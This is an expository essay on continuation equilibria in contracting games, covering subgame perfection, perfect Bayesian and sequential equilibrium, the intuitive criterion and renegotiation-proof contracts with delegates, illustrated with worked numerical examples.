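# Continuation Equilibria in Contracting Games: Why Subgame Perfection Is Not Enough When Contracts Can Be Renegotiated

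## What a continuation equilibrium is, and where beliefs come in

A contracting game is a model in which people offer one another binding contracts, accept or refuse them, and then act under the terms they accepted. Economists use such games to study wages, insurance, procurement and regulation. The principal is the party who pays under a contract, and the agent is the party who acts under it.

An equilibrium of a contracting game is a plan for every player such that nobody gains by changing only their own plan. The plans have to cover contracts that nobody ends up offering, because a firm that offers a low wage does so based on what it expects would happen if it offered a high one. An economist who gets that expectation wrong will get the low wage wrong too. Situations that never arise if everyone follows the equilibrium are "off path", and much of the theory concerns what to assume about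 them.

The assumptions matter most when the parties can renegotiate, that is, replace a signed contract with another before it has run its course. Events then take this order:

1. The principal offers a contract and the agent signs it. Both know the terms.
2. The agent works hard or takes it easy. The principal cannot see which.
3. One of the two offers a new contract.
4. The other accepts or refuses. After a refusal the old contract stays in force.
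5. The work succeeds or fails, and the principal pays what the contract in force lays down.

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1990) studies this sequence with the principal making the offer at step 3. The single take-it-or-leave-it proposal in step 4 also appears in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, where an insurer makes it to a firm.

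Suppose that hard work succeeds three times in four and light work once in four. The agent dislikes risk, and a wage of *w* gives him satisfaction √*w*. Hard work lowers his satisfaction by 2, light work lowers it by 1, and turning the job down leaves him with 0. The principal cares only about average profit. If the parties can never change the contract, the cheapest way to get the agent to work hard is to pay him 6.25 after a success and 0.25 after a failure, by Fudenberg and Tirole's formulas. Hard work then gives him ¾ × 2.5 + ¼ × 0.5 − 2 = 0, and light work gives him ¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so he is just willing to work hard. The contract costs the principal 4.75 on average if he works hard and 1.75 if he does not.

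### Subgames, and where they stop

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. Each node is a point at which somebody moves, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are at the ends. The moves that lead to a node are its history. When a player cannot tell which of several histories has occurred, the nodes they lead to form one information set, and the player's plan must be the same at every node in the set. A Nash equilibrium is a list of plans, one per player, in which each plan is a best reply to the others.

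A Nash equilibrium can rely on an empty threat. In the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, which gives the entrant 40 and the monopolist 50, or start a price war, which gives the entrant −10 and the monopolist 0. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium because the monopolist never has to carry out its threat. But if the firm did enter, the monopolist would earn more by sharing the market.

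In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy: the plans must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a node where the player to move knows exactly what has happened. It contains everything that can follow and does not split any information set. The price war fails Selten's test in the subgame that begins with entry. Selten later found the test too weak. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that the original name, "perfect", had been premature, renamed the old notion "subgame perfect", and introduced a stricter one.

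The contracting timeline shows the weakness of subgame perfection. A subgame begins once the parties have signed, since both know the contract. If the agent makes the new offer at step 3, the principal sees the offer but not the effort, so her information set contains two histories, one with hard work and one with light work. No subgame starts at her reply. None starts at the agent's offer either, because the part of the tree that follows hard work contains only one of her two nodes.

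Suppose the agent plans to work hard and offer nothing, and the principal plans to refuse any offer. Given her refusals, he cannot do better than 0. Given that he offers nothing, her plan to refuse does not lower her payoff. The plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the subgame that starts at the signing, and they are subgame perfect because no smaller subgame exists in which to test the refusals. But suppose the agent instead takes it easy and then proposes a sure wage of 1.5. The principal would save money by accepting, since the old contract would cost her 4.75 or 1.75, depending on his effort. Her plan still has her refuse.

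If the principal makes the offer instead, the problem largely goes away. The agent knows his own effort when he replies, so a subgame starts at his reply, and subgame perfection rules out a plan to refuse an offer he would rather accept. The principal makes her offer whatever effort he chose, so her beliefs about whether he worked hard or lightly come from the probabilities in his plan.

### One equilibrium for every possible contract

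The continuation game of a contract or offer is everything left to play after it. A continuation equilibrium is an equilibrium of that game. It consists of the players' plans and, where a player lacks information, beliefs.

Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, formally define a continuation equilibrium for contracts that fix some terms, such as a salary, and leave others, such as the pace of work, for the principal to choose later. The agent has private information and sends a message, which selects the fixed terms. The principal reads the message and chooses the rest. For a given contract, a continuation equilibrium consists of a plan for the agent's messages and, after each message, the principal's belief and her choice. Her beliefs must be consistent with the agent's plan under Bayes' rule. The agent must find his message optimal and the contract at least as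 good as his outside option. The principal's choice must be optimal, given her belief, after every message the contract allows, including those that nobody sends.

E(*c*) is the set of continuation equilibria that could follow contract *c*, and V(*c*, *e*) is the principal's payoff when *e* follows *c*. With a single principal, an equilibrium of the whole game consists of a rule that assigns one member *e*(*c*) of E(*c*) to every contract *c*, and a contract that maximizes V(*c*, *e*(*c*)). The rule must cover every contract she could offer, including those she doesn't.

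When E(*c*) has only one member, the rule must select it. When it has several, the rule can determine what the principal does. Suppose her present contract is worth 5 to her, and a new one could lead to a continuation worth 7 or one worth 3. She gains from offering the new contract if the rule selects the first continuation, and loses if it selects the second. She cannot choose the continuation herself, and Han and Xiong make the same point about a principal who deviates when several compete. Two economists who use different rules may therefore predict different contracts even if they agree on the players, the payoffs and the order of moves.

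### Beliefs about a hidden past

When E(*c*) has several members, beliefs are often the reason. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a set of plans together with a system of beliefs. At each information set, the player about to move assigns a probability to every history in the set. Every move must be optimal given those probabilities, a property called sequential rationality, and the probabilities must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) uses μ(*x*) for the player's belief in history *x* and V(*x*) for what the plan yields from there on. Sequential rationality then requires the sum of μ(*x*)V(*x*) over the information set to be at least as large as the same sum for any other plan.

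Let *x* be the probability that the principal attaches to hard work when she receives an offer. Keeping the old contract costs her 4.75*x* + 1.75(1 − *x*) on average, so she should accept any sure wage below that. This cost is at least 1.75 whatever she believes, so in a PBE she accepts 1.5. Because the agent foresees this, the contract no longer secures hard work. If he takes it easy and then proposes 1.5, his payoff is √1.5 − 1, about 0.22, compared with 0 if he works hard and makes no offer.

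A sure wage of 4.5 is another matter. The principal gains 0.25 by accepting if the agent worked hard and loses 2.75 if he did not, so she should accept only if *x* is at least 11/12. Bayes' rule would supply *x* if the agent's plan included the offer. Let *h* be the probability of hard work, and let *q* and *r* be the probabilities that he makes this offer after hard and after light work. Then

*x* = *hq* / (*hq* + (1 − *h*)*r*).

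If his plan never includes the offer, *q* and *r* are both zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The economist may then assign the principal any belief and have her accept or refuse. In *Lecture 3*, notes for a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) attributes the large number of equilibria in such games to this freedom.

The phrase "wherever it applies" can be read in more than one way. On the weakest reading, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule only along the equilibrium path. Suppose that nobody offers a certain contract, and that the agent plans to work hard under it. Because the whole continuation after that contract has probability zero, the principal may believe that the agent did not work hard, even though he planned to. Merotto and Wolitzky point out that this version of PBE does not even imply subgame perfection. Han and Xiong's definition avoids the problem because it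 takes the contract as given and applies Bayes' rule anew from that point.

Even so, an equilibrium can rest on strange beliefs. Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example, which can be recast with a seller and a buyer. A product is good or bad with equal chance, and neither knows which. Buying is worth 1 to the buyer if the product is good and −2 if it is bad. The seller, who always wants a sale, chooses a test, and the buyer sees both the test and its result. The seller's best test passes every good product and half of the bad ones. A product that passes is then good with probability two-thirds, just enough for the buyer to buy. But there is also a weak PBE in which the seller chooses a fully revealing test because, if the seller switched to the lenient one, the buyer would take a pass as proof that the product is bad. The seller knows no more about the product than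 the buyer does, so the switch can't be evidence about it. Watson also finds that many applied papers never say which version of PBE they use.

### Trembles, and why they do not settle the matter for contracts

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, offered a systematic way to fill in the missing beliefs. Suppose that every player, at every information set, takes each available action with at least a tiny probability, as if the hand might tremble. Every information set is then reached with positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one. A sequential equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs in which every move is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs are the limit of those calculated in this way as the trembles shrink to zero.

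The construction rules out the buyer's odd inference in a version of Watson's example with finitely many tests. The seller's tremble towards the lenient test is equally likely for good and bad products, so the buyer learns nothing about quality from it. The construction does not, however, determine the belief of the principal who receives an offer of 4.5. The agent knows his effort, so his trembles towards that offer may be far more common after light work than after hard work, or the reverse. The principal can therefore assign any probability between 0 and 1 to hard work.

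Some game theorists also think that where the construction does restrict beliefs, it restricts them too much, because it treats trembles at different points as independent. Merotto and Wolitzky describe three firms, A, B and C, each of which earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5 if it invests and 0 if it does not. A and B decide at the same time, and C sees only B's decision. In equilibrium all three invest. Suppose that B unexpectedly stays out. In a sequential equilibrium C must still believe that A invested, so it invests too. Under Merotto and Wolitzky's own version of PBE, C may suspect that some shock has hit both A and B, and it stays out if it puts the chance that A invested below one half. The question of whether a surprise from one party should change one's view of another comes up again when a principal makes secret offers to several people.

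Contracts pose a more basic obstacle because Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium for finite games, and a wage can be any amount of money. Their definition requires trembles that give every action positive probability. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, explain that this is impossible when a player has uncountably many actions.

Replacing the continuum of wages with a fine grid, solving the finite game and letting the grid grow finer can give the wrong answer, as an example from Myerson and Reny shows. Nature draws a number θ, which is 1 with probability ¼ and 2 otherwise. Player 1 does not see θ and picks *x* between 0 and 1. Player 2 sees only *x* raised to the power θ and tries to guess θ. Player 1 wants the guess to be 1, whatever θ is. On any grid, however fine, player 1 can pick the largest available number below 1. Its square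 root is not on the grid, so a player 2 who sees that number knows that θ is 1 and guesses 1. This gives player 1 an expected payoff of at least ¼. In the true game, every number strictly between 0 and 1 has a square root that player 1 could have picked, so player 2 can never be sure of θ, and player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

Myerson and Reny built an equilibrium concept for infinite games from approximately optimal plans. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) later defined sequential equilibrium itself for games in which players observe one another's actions with suitable noise. This condition excludes games in which someone chooses from a continuum and others see the choice exactly. Most models treat a contract offer this way, since the person who signs can read the wage. Applied work on contracts therefore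 mostly uses PBE, and each author must decide which beliefs to allow after an unexpected move.

### Reading an offer as a deliberate choice

A refinement is an extra condition that rules out some equilibria, usually by limiting beliefs off the equilibrium path. The best-known is the intuitive criterion, from Cho and Kreps (1987), *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. In these games, a sender with private information, the sender's "type", makes a move that a receiver sees and answers. Under the intuitive criterion, a receiver who sees an unexpected move gives zero probability to any type that could not gain from making it, however the receiver might sensibly answer.

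Suppose type θ gets *u*\*(θ) in equilibrium, and let *s* be an unexpected move. Let Θ be the set of all types and, for any set of types T, let BR(T, *s*) be the set of answers to *s* that are optimal for some belief confined to T. Let T(*s*) be the set of types θ that would get at least *u*\*(θ) from the answer in BR(Θ, *s*) that is best for them. The equilibrium fails if, for some unexpected move *s*, some type θ would get more than *u*\*(θ) even from the answer in BR(T(*s*), *s*) that is worst for it.

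A good test case is the labour market with two types of worker that Wolitzky takes from Michael Spence's 1974 work. Nine workers in ten have productivity 2 and the tenth has productivity 1. Employers see a worker's education *s* but not his productivity, and pay him what they expect him to produce. Education adds nothing to output and costs a worker *s* divided by his productivity. In one PBE, nobody studies and everybody earns 1.9. The employers' belief that anyone who does study has productivity 1 sustains this equilibrium.

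Suppose a worker has education 0.15. The highest wage that any belief could justify is 2, which would leave a less productive worker with 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, less than the 1.9 he already gets. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.075 = 1.925, which is more. By the criterion, employers must conclude that the worker has productivity 2 and pay him 2. More productive workers then have a reason to study, so the equilibrium fails. Cho and Kreps showed that with two types, only one equilibrium outcome survives the criterion. Here, the less productive workers do not study and earn 1. The more productive workers study up to *s* = 1, where the others no longer gain by imitating them, and end up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both types are worse off than in the equilibrium that the criterion rules out.

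This way of thinking is called forward induction. In backward induction, the logic of subgame perfection, players consider only what is best from the current point on. In forward induction, they also assume that an unexpected earlier move was made on purpose, and they infer what the player who made it must know or intend for the choice to make sense. A tremble, by contrast, is a mistake and may reveal nothing about what the player knows or intends.

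Cho and Kreps motivated the intuitive criterion with an imaginary speech in which the sender points out that only certain types would have a reason to make the move. Wolitzky records an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the model should include the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them. He also lists ways around the objection, such as assuming that receivers observe moves with some noise, so that no move is a complete surprise, or deriving the meaning of rare moves from a process in which people learn by experience.

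With three or more types in the labour market, the criterion no longer singles out one equilibrium. It excludes the lowest type only at levels of education that would be unattractive to him even at the top type's wage, while a middle type who studies that much can count only on a wage a little above his own productivity. The criterion also doesn't help the principal who faces a proposed sure wage of 4.5. If she accepted, the agent would get √4.5, about 2.12, whereas the old contract gives him 2 if he worked hard and 1 if he did not (before the cost of effort, which he has already borne). Both kinds of agent would gain, so the criterion excludes neither, and she can still either accept or refuse.

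### Renegotiation-proof contracts, and two kinds of refusal

A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties will not replace it when they get the chance. When the principal makes the offer, Fudenberg and Tirole require that no other contract lower her expected wage bill, given her belief about the agent's effort, while leaving the agent at least as well off whichever effort he chose. The contract that pays 6.25 or 0.25 fails this test if she is sure that he worked hard. He has already made the effort, so a sure wage of 4 would satisfy him as much as the gamble and save her 0.75 on average. She gains less from offering a safe wage when she is less certain that he worked hard, because it also attracts an agent who did not. In this setting, economists lose nothing by studying only renegotiation-proof contracts, because the principal could have offered the final contract at the start.

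When the better-informed side makes the offer, whether a contract survives depends on which replies the equilibrium concept allows the other side to plan. Subgame perfection can allow two kinds of implausible reply. The first is not optimal under any belief, as when the principal turns down a sure wage of 1.5, and PBE rules it out. The second is optimal, but only under a belief that is hard to credit, as when employers take a little education as proof of low productivity. PBE allows this reply, and removing it takes a refinement, about which economists disagree. In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) found both problems in a pair of small games that look nearly identical, in which a player hires a delegate. In one game she should accept the delegate's new contract whatever she believes, while in the other a suitable belief can justify refusing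 it.

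## Contracts with a delegate: how subgame perfection fails (from 1988)

A player whose threats nobody believes may do better by hiring someone else to carry them out. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed this in 1956 and 1960, according to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitment in games. If the player has an agent play the game under irrevocable instructions, opponents have to respond to those instructions, whatever the player would now prefer.

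A small bargaining game shows the gain. Player 1 proposes one of two ways to split 3 dollars. Move L gives player 1 two dollars and player 2 one, and move R gives player 1 one dollar and player 2 two. Player 2 then accepts the split (r) or rejects it (l), in which case both get nothing. Since one dollar is better than none, player 2 accepts either split, so the only subgame perfect outcome is that player 1 proposes L and player 2 accepts. In another Nash equilibrium, player 2 plans to reject L, so player 1 proposes R. Player 2 prefers this equilibrium, but her threat is empty because she would accept L if player 1 proposed it.

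Now suppose player 2 is a principal who hires a delegate to play the game in her place. The delegate receives player 2's payoff from the game and pays her 2 if he accepts the split and 0.5 if he rejects it. After R, he gets 2 − 2 = 0 by accepting and −0.5 by rejecting, so he accepts. After L, he gets 1 − 2 = −1 by accepting and −0.5 by rejecting, so he carries out the threat to reject. If player 1 knows this, player 1 proposes R.

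### Why the pair would tear the contract up

Suppose player 1 proposes L anyway. The delegate is about to lose 0.5 and the principal to collect 0.5, a total of zero. If he accepted the split, they would have a dollar between them. He can offer to accept it and pay her 0.75 instead, which would leave him with 0.25 and make both better off. If she knows that player 1 played L, a subgame begins at her reply, and subgame perfection is enough to make her agree. Player 1 foresees the new deal and proposes L.

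The argument does not depend on the numbers. A delegate helps the principal only by threatening something that would cost the two of them money in total, since she could credibly make any other threat herself. Once player 1 has ignored the threat, the principal and delegate can rewrite the contract to avoid the loss and share the savings. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that delegation leaves only the subgame perfect outcome if the parties can rewrite contracts without friction and the contracts are complete, meaning that payments can depend on everything that happens in the game. This holds whether or not player 1 can read the contract. An economist who argues that delegation creates commitment therefore has to identify the friction that prevents the rewriting.

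Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found that private information can make a contract with a third party a credible commitment even when it can be renegotiated. For example, an established firm might promise its workers high severance pay. Layoffs are then expensive, so the firm will keep its staff and output even if a rival enters the market, and a rival who knows this may stay out. But once a rival has irreversibly entered, the firm and its workers would both rather drop the severance pay and cut output, as *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* explains. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they do so, and the contract does not deter entry.

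The outcome can change if the firm knows something about its business that the workers don't when they propose new terms. The workers might agree to cuts when business is poor, but then a firm that was doing well would have a reason to pretend it wasn't. There may be no terms that only a firm in trouble would choose, in which case output can stay higher than the rival would like. Private information usually harms people who sign a contract to share risk, but Dewatripont points out that it can help people who sign one to commit themselves against an outsider, because it keeps them from undoing the commitment.

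In the model of Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints*, renegotiation can fail even without private information. Everyone sees player 1's move and the contract can depend on it, but the principal and the agent cannot transfer utility at a fixed rate. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the delegate could compensate the principal dollar for dollar. If a dollar is worth much more to the person who gives it up than to the person who receives it, there may be no new terms that both prefer, even when a change would bring in more money. The original contract then keeps some commitment power in a certain class of two-stage games.

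Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied two principals whose agents move at the same time and have private information about their own circumstances. Each principal can announce a contract publicly and then renegotiate it secretly, so outsiders cannot be sure the announced terms still hold. An announcement can still influence the other side, but whether it does depends on two features. The first is whether a higher action by one agent makes the other want a higher action too, as often happens with prices, or a lower one, as often happens with output. The second is whether an opponent's action directly helps or hurts the principal.

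### Contracts that player 1 cannot read

Outsiders seldom see how a firm pays its managers or a client pays a lawyer. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that such a hidden contract cannot commit anyone, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes go, if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Player 1 cannot react to hidden terms, so the principal picks the contract that does best against the move she expects from Player 1. The outcome is one she could have reached by playing for herself. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail, in which case clauses that exist only to share risk or reward effort may also commit the agent.

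Even where the conditions hold, the result is less informative about games in which players move in turn, because such games often have Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. The bargaining game has one with outcome L and one with outcome R, and a hidden contract might move play from the first to the second. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002; published 2004) showed that this can happen in almost any finite two-person game in which players move in turn, if hiring is cheap. The paper assumes complete contracts and no renegotiation.

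Their example is a bargaining game with larger stakes. A low offer gives player 1 five dollars and player 2 one, and a high offer gives player 1 one dollar and player 2 five. Player 2 can answer in person or hire a delegate, and player 1 sees whether there is a delegate but not the contract's terms. Suppose hiring costs player 2 one dollar in all. She can choose between two contracts. The tough one pays the delegate if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, and the weak one pays him if he accepts either offer.

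In one kind of sequential equilibrium, player 2 hires the delegate, mostly or always on the tough contract, and player 1 makes the high offer, which leaves player 2 with $4. In another kind, player 2 answers in person, player 1 makes the low offer, and player 2 gets $1. She does not hire a delegate because player 1 would make the delegate the low offer too. The low offer earns player 1 $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while the high offer always earns $1. The low offer is therefore optimal if player 1 thinks the chance of a weak contract is at least one in five.

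Koçkesen and Ok doubt this last belief. If player 2 hired a weak delegate and got the low offer, she would be left with nothing after her costs, when she could have had 1 by answering in person. They describe two ways to interpret an unexpected delegate. Player 1 may think that player 2 made a mistake, in which case the contract could be anything. Or player 1 may conclude that the assumption that player 2 would answer in person was wrong, and that she is following an equilibrium in which she hires. David Kreps called refinements based on the second idea "mistaken theory" refinements. Koçkesen and Ok find it more convincing here because hiring someone takes time, money and thought, and people rarely do it by accident.

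They turned the idea into a refinement of sequential equilibrium. If some sequential equilibrium leads to the point where a player is first surprised, the player's beliefs and later moves must match those of at least one such equilibrium. An equilibrium that meets this condition is "well-supported". In every sequential equilibrium in which a delegate appears, player 1 makes the high offer. Player 1 must therefore also make it on meeting a delegate unexpectedly, which gives player 2 a reason to hire one, so the equilibrium without a delegate fails. More generally, suppose some Nash equilibrium in which player 1 acts optimally at every turn would give player 2 more than the subgame perfect outcome does. Then, if hiring costs little enough, player 2 hires a delegate in every well-supported equilibrium.

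Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge a weak point in the result. After a high offer, both contracts leave player 2 with 4. After a low offer, the weak contract leaves her with 0 and the tough one with −1. So if player 1 cannot see the contract, player 2 never does better with the tough one and sometimes does worse. If game theorists discard plans of this kind and then analyze what remains, they also eliminate the equilibrium with a delegate. That equilibrium survives if there is even a small chance that player 1 sees the contract. Experiments have not settled the matter. Fershtman and Gneezy ran one on delegated bargaining in 2001, and Koçkesen and Ok report that some of its results do not really fit any theory in the literature. They do not count it as a test of their own theory, because it defined contracts differently and did not let the players who delegated play for themselves.

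The possibility of renegotiation also limits the result. After a low offer, a tough delegate and his principal could gain a dollar by changing the contract so that he accepts. The threat to reject remains credible if writing a new contract costs at least that dollar. It is not credible if rewriting is free and both know what player 1 offered.

### An offer the principal should accept whatever she believes

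Gerratana and Koçkesen combined secret contracts with free renegotiation, in a 2008 working paper that became Gerratana and Koçkesen (2012), *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. The friction in their model is that the principal sees what her delegate does but never learns what player 1 did. A seller may know that her agent has sold an item without knowing the price, for example, as Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out. The delegate's payment *f* can then depend only on his own action. The game runs as follows:

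1. The principal offers the delegate a contract, which player 1 does not see, and he accepts or declines it.
2. Player 1 chooses L or R. The delegate sees the choice and the principal does not.
3. The delegate acts at once or offers the principal a new contract.
4. If he has made an offer, she accepts or refuses it, and then he acts.

One of their two examples is a "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to match but disagree about which match is better. If player 1 chooses L and player 2 follows with l, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If they play R and r, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they don't match, both get 0. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, player 2 matches whatever player 1 does, so player 1 picks L. Player 2 would rather commit to playing r whatever player 1 does, because player 1 would then do best to pick R.

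A contract that charges the delegate 2 for r and slightly more than 3 for l commits him to r only if the principal refuses to renegotiate. After R, he breaks even with r and loses slightly more than 3 with l. After L, he loses 2 with r and slightly more than 2 with l, so he strictly prefers r in both cases. A charge of exactly 3 for l would leave him indifferent after L. But suppose player 1 chooses L and the delegate then offers to pay the principal a flat 2.5, whatever he does. If the principal accepts, the delegate plays l and ends up with 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is better than −2.

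Subgame perfection allows the principal to refuse. No subgame begins when the delegate signs the contract, because player 1 cannot tell one contract from another. No subgame begins between player 1's move and the principal's reply either, because the principal cannot tell L from R, just as the principal in the wage example could not tell hard work from light. The only subgames smaller than the whole game begin after the principal has answered an offer, when the delegate has only his own action left to choose.

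Her refusals therefore only need to be part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose the principal offers the contract described and refuses every later offer. The delegate signs any contract that will not lose him money if player 1 picks R, makes no new offers, and chooses the action that pays him best. Player 1 picks R. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 from L. The delegate gets 0, and a new offer would not help him because the principal would refuse it. The principal gets 2, the most player 2 can get after R, and she cannot influence player 1 with a contract that player 1 does not see. Since nobody gains by changing plans and the delegate's last choice is optimal wherever it arises, the outcome R, r is subgame perfect.

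A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires her reply to be optimal given some belief. Let *x* be the probability she gives to R when the flat offer arrives. If she refuses, the delegate plays r under the old contract whichever move he saw, and she collects 2*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2. If she accepts, she collects 2.5, so she must accept whatever she believes. The delegate will then make the offer after L and play l. Player 1 will get 2 from L instead of 1 from R, so the old contract no longer deters L. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that L followed by l is the only outcome that a renegotiable contract can support in this game.

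The charge is set slightly above 3 because at exactly 3 a delegate who has seen L is indifferent between l and r. An equilibrium could then have him switch to l after the principal refuses an offer, which would bring her 3 and could justify her in refusing 2.5. Gerratana and Koçkesen assume that he acts the same way under the old contract whether or not she has just refused an offer. Any charge above 3 makes that assumption unnecessary.

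### An offer she may refuse

Their other example is the bargaining game over 3 dollars, with the contract that charges the delegate 2 for accepting a split and 0.5 for turning it down. When the principal knew that player 1 had proposed L, she agreed to take 0.75 instead. This time she does not know. If player 1 proposed L, refusing the new contract brings her 0.5, and if player 1 proposed R, it brings her 2. She should refuse whenever

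2*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.75,

that is, whenever she thinks the chance of R is at least one in six. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's equilibrium, she takes any unexpected offer as a sign that player 1 proposed R, and she refuses every contract that would bring her less than 2. A delegate who has seen L cannot afford to pay 2, since that would leave him with −1 instead of −0.5. He therefore makes no offer and turns the split down, and player 1 proposes R. Katz was the first to show that a threat can survive in this way in an ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single proposal and the other accepts it or turns it down.

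The principal's belief that player 1 proposed R passes the intuitive criterion, a natural check on whether the belief is merely convenient. The criterion excludes any delegate who could not gain from the unexpected move. A delegate who has seen R gets 0 under the old contract, but if the principal accepted 0.75, he would take the split and get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The criterion therefore does not exclude him, and she may go on believing that player 1 proposed R. A different offer would not help either. After L, the two can both gain only if the delegate accepts the split and pays more than 0.5 and less than 1.5, and a delegate who had seen R would also gain from paying any such amount.

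Her suspicion is well founded, because she cannot tell whether the delegate needs the discount he is asking for. If she were willing to accept 0.75, a delegate who had seen R would also ask for it. As long as player 1 is expected to propose R, nearly every such request would come from a delegate who could give her the full 2, and she would be wrong to agree. In the battle of the sexes she has no reason for such suspicion, because the old contract would bring her 2 in either case and the new one brings her more.

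### Which contracts survive

To generalise from the examples, Gerratana and Koçkesen defined what it takes for a contract to be renegotiation-proof when the delegate makes the offer. Let *f* be the existing contract, under which the delegate plays *b*(*a*) after player 1's move *a*. Let *g* be a new contract under which he would play *b*′(*a*), with *b*′ being a plan that he would actually want to follow under *g*. Suppose that after some move *a* both he and the principal would be better off with *g*. Then *f* is renegotiation-proof only if there is some move *a*′ after which she would get no more from *g* than from *f*:

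*f*(*b*(*a*′)) ≥ *g*(*b*′(*a*′)).

She can then refuse *g* because she believes that player 1 chose *a*′. The condition has to hold for every *g* and every *a* of this kind.

Strong renegotiation-proofness adds the intuitive criterion's requirement that, after *a*′, the delegate be at least as well off with *g* as with *f*, since otherwise he would not have offered *g*. This requirement makes no difference if his action under *g* after *a*′ is worth at least as much to the pair as his action under *f*, because he then gains at least as much as the principal loses. The definitions can differ only if *g* would lead to a worse action for the pair after every move other than *a*. The delegate might then lose along with the principal after each of those moves, and she could no longer use them to justify a refusal.

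When player 1 has only two moves, the condition compares what the principal collects after each one. In the bargaining game, the most the delegate would pay for a new contract after L is the 0.5 he already owes plus the dollar the pair would gain. The principal can refuse if the old contract brings her at least that much after R, so she must collect at least 1 more after R than after L. She collects 1.5 more. Any contract that makes the delegate carry out the threat meets this condition, because he turns down L only if accepting costs him at least 1 more than turning it down. In the battle of the sexes, the pair would also gain 1 by rewriting the contract after L. But the commitment there is to play r in all cases, so a contract that depends only on the delegate's action must bring the principal the same amount after L as after R, and no choice of charges can meet the condition.

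Contracts that cannot depend on player 1's move have a further limit, even without renegotiation. Suppose the principal wanted the delegate to accept L and turn down R. After L, he accepts only if 1 − *f*(r) ≥ −*f*(l), so accepting can cost at most 1 more than turning the split down. After R, he turns it down only if −*f*(l) ≥ 2 − *f*(r), so accepting must cost at least 2 more. No contract can do both, because accepting is worth more to him after R than after L, a property called increasing differences. When moves can be ranked in this way, the delegate's plan has to be increasing, meaning that a higher move by player 1 never leads him to a lower action. Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that secret contracts without renegotiation can support exactly those Nash equilibria in which player 2's plan is increasing. With renegotiation, the plan must also be renegotiation-proof.

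For a large class of economic games, the second requirement excludes little or nothing more. One example is Stackelberg competition, in which one firm chooses its output and a second firm sees it before choosing its own. Suppose each unit earns 12 minus the total output of both firms. Without contracts, the leader makes 6 units and the follower 3, for profits of 18 and 9. If they chose at the same moment, each would make 4 and earn 16. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that the follower's contract with a delegate can support any outcome in which the leader makes at least its simultaneous-move output, the leader does not run a loss, and the follower's output is the best reply to the leader's. If the possible output levels lie close together, the follower can therefore earn nearly 16. Its delegate would keep output at about 4 even if the leader made 6, and the leader would then earn only 12.

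The result also covers outcomes in which the leader earns more than 6 and the follower earns less than 9. The follower cannot do better by writing a different contract, because the contract is hidden and the leader acts on what it expects the contract to be. Similarly, in the ultimatum game with many possible offers, every offer can be an equilibrium outcome.

In Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 version, player 2 plays the game herself and signs a side contract with a third party, such as a lender. Among other objections, they consider whether the contract containing the threat might be like the tough contract in Koçkesen and Ok's example, never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They show that the side contract is not. The objection has more force against the delegate's contract in the bargaining game. If the principal charged a flat 2, the delegate would accept either split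 and the principal would get 2 after L as well as after R. The contract with the threat also brings her 2 after R, but only 0.5 after L.

The objection no longer holds if the delegate refuses any contract that could leave him with a loss. A flat charge could then be at most 1, because he receives only 1 after L. A contract that charges 2 for accepting the split and 0 for rejecting it never leaves him with a loss, and it pays her 2 after R. Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a similar requirement for the third party and find that it does not change the possible outcomes, though it may change how the parties share the money.

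The result depends on player 1's move staying hidden from both the courts and the principal. If the move became known to both before payments fell due, the delegate could offer to pay 0.75 if player 1 had proposed L and a little more than the old contract required if player 1 had proposed R. The principal would gain in either case, so she would have no reason to refuse, whatever she believed. The threat also fails if the principal and the delegate see the move but cannot prove it in court. The contract then cannot depend on the move, but the principal knows exactly when a new offer is worth taking.

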